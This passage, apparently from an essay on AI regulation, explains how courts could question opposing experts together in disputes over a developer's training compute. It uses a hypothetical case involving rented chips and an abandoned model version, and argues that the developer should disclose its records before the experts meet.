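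Courts can reduce that bias by questioning the experts together, a practice that Australian judges developed and English judges also use. The experts first write down where they agree and disagree. The judge then takes them through the disagreements, and each can answer and question the other. In the hypothetical case, the two training experts would agree that the rented chips performed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the hearing could focus on the abandoned version.

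Having opposing experts discuss the evidence together works best when an informed judge, regulator or arbitrator makes the decision, because jurors might think that a judge who led the discussion favoured one side. A developer's expert would also have an advantage, since an outsider can't contradict a claim about the company's internal systems on the spot. The developer should therefore have to hand over the relevant records well before the experts meet, and its expert should not be allowed to rely on anything the other side has not seen.
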